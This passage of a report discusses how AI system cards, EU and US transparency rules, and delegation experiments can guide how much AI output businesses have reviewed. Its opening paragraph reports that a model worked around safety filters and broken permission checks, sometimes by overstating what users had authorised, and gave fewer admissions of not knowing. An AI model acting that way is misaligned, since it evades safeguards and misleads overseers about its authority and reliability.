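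Some of the known failures affect how reviewers should work. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to admit not knowing the answer, and it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall accuracy score was about the same, but a reviewer would get fewer warnings. In its own use, Anthropic also found cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs.

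All this information goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a company that uses system cards to set its review levels has to read a new one several times a year.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the information in the table, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders would not normally be classed as high-risk.

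Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy customers can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could lower it. They must also describe the human oversight arrangements.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

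Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before starting to use the system.

None of the three articles specifies what share of outputs to check, although Article 14 requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. If a company assigned one trained reviewer to 1,000 decisions a day, a regulator would have to argue that this wasn't effective oversight. The company would still need something like the break-even rule to choose how many outputs to check.

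Buyers can't rely on these duties yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under separate rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and show regulators the results if they ask. It must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The Act's minimum list of what these companies must be told includes items such as intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not error rates. A company that only uses a finished chatbot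 isn't entitled to this documentation.

A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply and includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers of the most powerful models also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on severe risks, and to publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new one, including its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Everyday business errors, such as misread invoices, fall far below that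 threshold. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office tells federal agencies that buy language models to ask sellers for a usage policy, a model or system card, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Private companies can put the same requests in their contracts.

| Rules | Owed to regulators | Owed to business customers | Owed to the public |
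|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Technical documentation and reports of serious incidents | Instructions for use, with expected accuracy and oversight measures | An entry in an EU database for many systems |
| EU, general-purpose models | Test results on request, and risk reports for the most powerful models | Documentation for companies that build the model into products | A summary of the training data |
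| California, largest models | Reports of critical safety incidents | Nothing separate | Intended uses and restrictions, and risk summaries from large developers |

These rules therefore require developers to tell the public about training data and disasters, but not about how often a model gets ordinary work wrong. Developers will have to give business customers that figure only for high-risk systems. Anthropic published its results for legal and office work although none of these rules required it to, and other developers may publish less.

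The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the December 2025 edition, although the questions also changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index covers subjects such as training data and computing power as well as testing, so a high score doesn't mean a developer publishes what a company needs to plan human review.

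In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guideline on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Better reports would make scores easier to compare, but a buyer would still have to work out what a score means for its own reviewers.

### Choosing among ten AI systems

Economists call a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues simulated one with 330 people recruited online in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026). Each person made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or delegate each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a bonus for every correct answer.

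Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the participants didn't know how many. Half of the main groups saw only the systems' names, while the others also saw an accuracy label for each system. Every good system had a label of about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent software that does well in tests and badly in use. The remaining bad systems had a label of about 65%.

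The table shows how often a delegated answer would be right if people picked a system at random or picked one with a high label. These figures follow from the design. The last column shows how many more correct answers people actually got with labels than without them.

| Bad systems out of ten | Right if picked at random | Right if picked by high label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
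|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels made no detectable difference to how often people delegated in any of the three markets, though they should have increased delegation a lot when there were six bad systems. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time by themselves, so in that case the labels should have made delegating better than working alone instead of worse. People did better with the labels because they chose better systems.

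Across the groups with and without labels, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and 33% when nine were. This drop was much too small, since most people should have delegated almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

A separate group of 30 people faced one good system and nine bad ones, and saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and so got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been overconfident, distrusted AI or preferred to stay in control.

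The bad systems were unrealistically bad, with accuracy below what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which rarely happens in an office. Even with those advantages, better information helped participants choose a system much more than it helped them decide how much to delegate.

### Charts of where the AI does well

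People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which cases to handle themselves. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) tested giving 240 people in the United States more detailed information. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from that person's age, education, occupation and working hours. The AI system available for the task had been right 77% of the time in testing.

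The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four groups. One got no extra information, one saw charts of how income varies with the four characteristics, one saw charts of how the AI's accuracy varies with them, and one saw both sets. People who got charts had to spend at least a minute on them. Everyone then rated the AI's general ability. For each of twelve cases, they rated how well suited the AI was to the case and decided whether to delegate it. They got no feedback along the way.

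| Information | General rating of the AI | Average rating on individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 74.7% |
| Income charts | 71.4% | 77.9% |
| AI accuracy charts | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 71.5% | 79.9% |

Without extra information, people rated the AI almost 10 points higher on individual cases than they had rated it overall, a gap Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". The gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 3 points among people who saw only the accuracy charts, and the researchers conclude that performance information removed the bias.

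The averages suggest a different explanation. People who saw the accuracy charts rated the AI on individual cases almost exactly as people without information did. Their gap was smaller because their general rating, which they gave after seeing the charts, was 7 points higher. The AI was right 77% of the time, so if the ratings can be compared with accuracy at all, the people without information were too pessimistic at first rather than too optimistic about individual cases. A rough calculation from the published results also suggests that chance could explain the difference between the 3-point gap and the 6.5-point gap in the group with income charts.

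The charts made people act more on their judgement of the particular case. People were more likely to delegate a case when they rated the AI higher on it than they had in general. Compared with no information, this link was about three times as strong with the accuracy charts and about twice as strong with both sets of charts. Among people who saw both sets, ratings of individual cases also followed their earlier general ratings less closely. An extra point in the general rating went with only 0.1 extra points on individual cases, compared with 0.47 among people who saw no charts.

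Acting on case-by-case judgements helps only if those judgements pick out the right cases. Spitzer and Holstein found no significant improvement in the share of correct results, but the estimate is imprecise. For the accuracy charts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points worse to 8 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible.

Yin and colleagues had found in a speed-dating experiment that people followed a model more when its stated accuracy was higher, at least until they saw its results. Their participants saw the model's prediction before making a final choice, but people in these two experiments had to hand over the decision without seeing the answer. Having to delegate in this way may make people more reluctant to give up their own judgement.

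The participants saw one or two figures per system, or a short set of charts that they had to look at, rather than anything like a system card. In practice, a finance director doesn't have to look at a disclosure on page 192 of a PDF. The experiments also had no reviewers, so they can't show whether better information leads companies to check the right amount of work.

### Turning a score into advice about review

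The legal results in Anthropic's system card show how much the choice of metric can matter. The Legal Agent Benchmark, created by the legal software company Harvey, gives a model a folder of documents and a short request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, typically with 56 requirements. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the requirements, but met every requirement in only 19.09% of the tasks.

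Both figures are correct, but a company that used the wrong one to plan its reviews could lose a lot of money. In the earlier example of a company processing 1,000 documents a week, review is worthwhile above an error rate of about 21% if each missed error costs $30. A manager who reads "91%" as the share of good documents would expect 9% to be faulty and stop reviewing. If 81% were actually faulty, that decision would cost about $14,400 a week.

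The two figures together also show that the model does some tasks much better than others. If each requirement had the same independent chance of failure, the model would meet every requirement on only about 11% of tasks with the shortest checklists, which have 23 requirements, and on fewer than one in 200 tasks with a typical checklist. A breakdown by area of law might show which tasks need the most review.

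A more useful version of the score could read:

Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 1,235 simulated legal assignments at its highest effort setting. It met every requirement in about one assignment in five, and in the rest it missed about one requirement in nine on average. Another of Anthropic's models graded the work against checklists written by experts. In a separate test of 120 unpublished assignments, it met every requirement in about one in six. The results do not show how serious the mistakes were, or how often the model succeeds on every try at the same assignment. For these reasons, a qualified person should check every document, and buyers should test the model on their own work before they reduce checking.

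The numbers come directly from the tests, except for "one requirement in nine", which follows from the two published rates if every assignment counts equally. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the 120 unpublished assignments, so the low success rate doesn't depend only on Anthropic's own test.

There is much less evidence on how readers would respond. Erlei and colleagues tested accuracy figures, which helped people choose a system. Spitzer and Holstein tested a breakdown by type of case, which changed what people delegated without clearly improving the results. Neither experiment tested a description of the grader, a list of what is unknown or a recommended level of review. The rewrite could do harm if "one in five" discourages people from using a tool whose drafts meet most of the requirements and would save a lawyer time.

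Researchers could test whether fuller disclosure changes decisions by giving some managers the usual score and others the longer statement. Each manager would decide how many of 100 documents to have checked, and would lose part of a bonus for every review and every missed error. Whichever version left managers with more of their bonus would be the better one.
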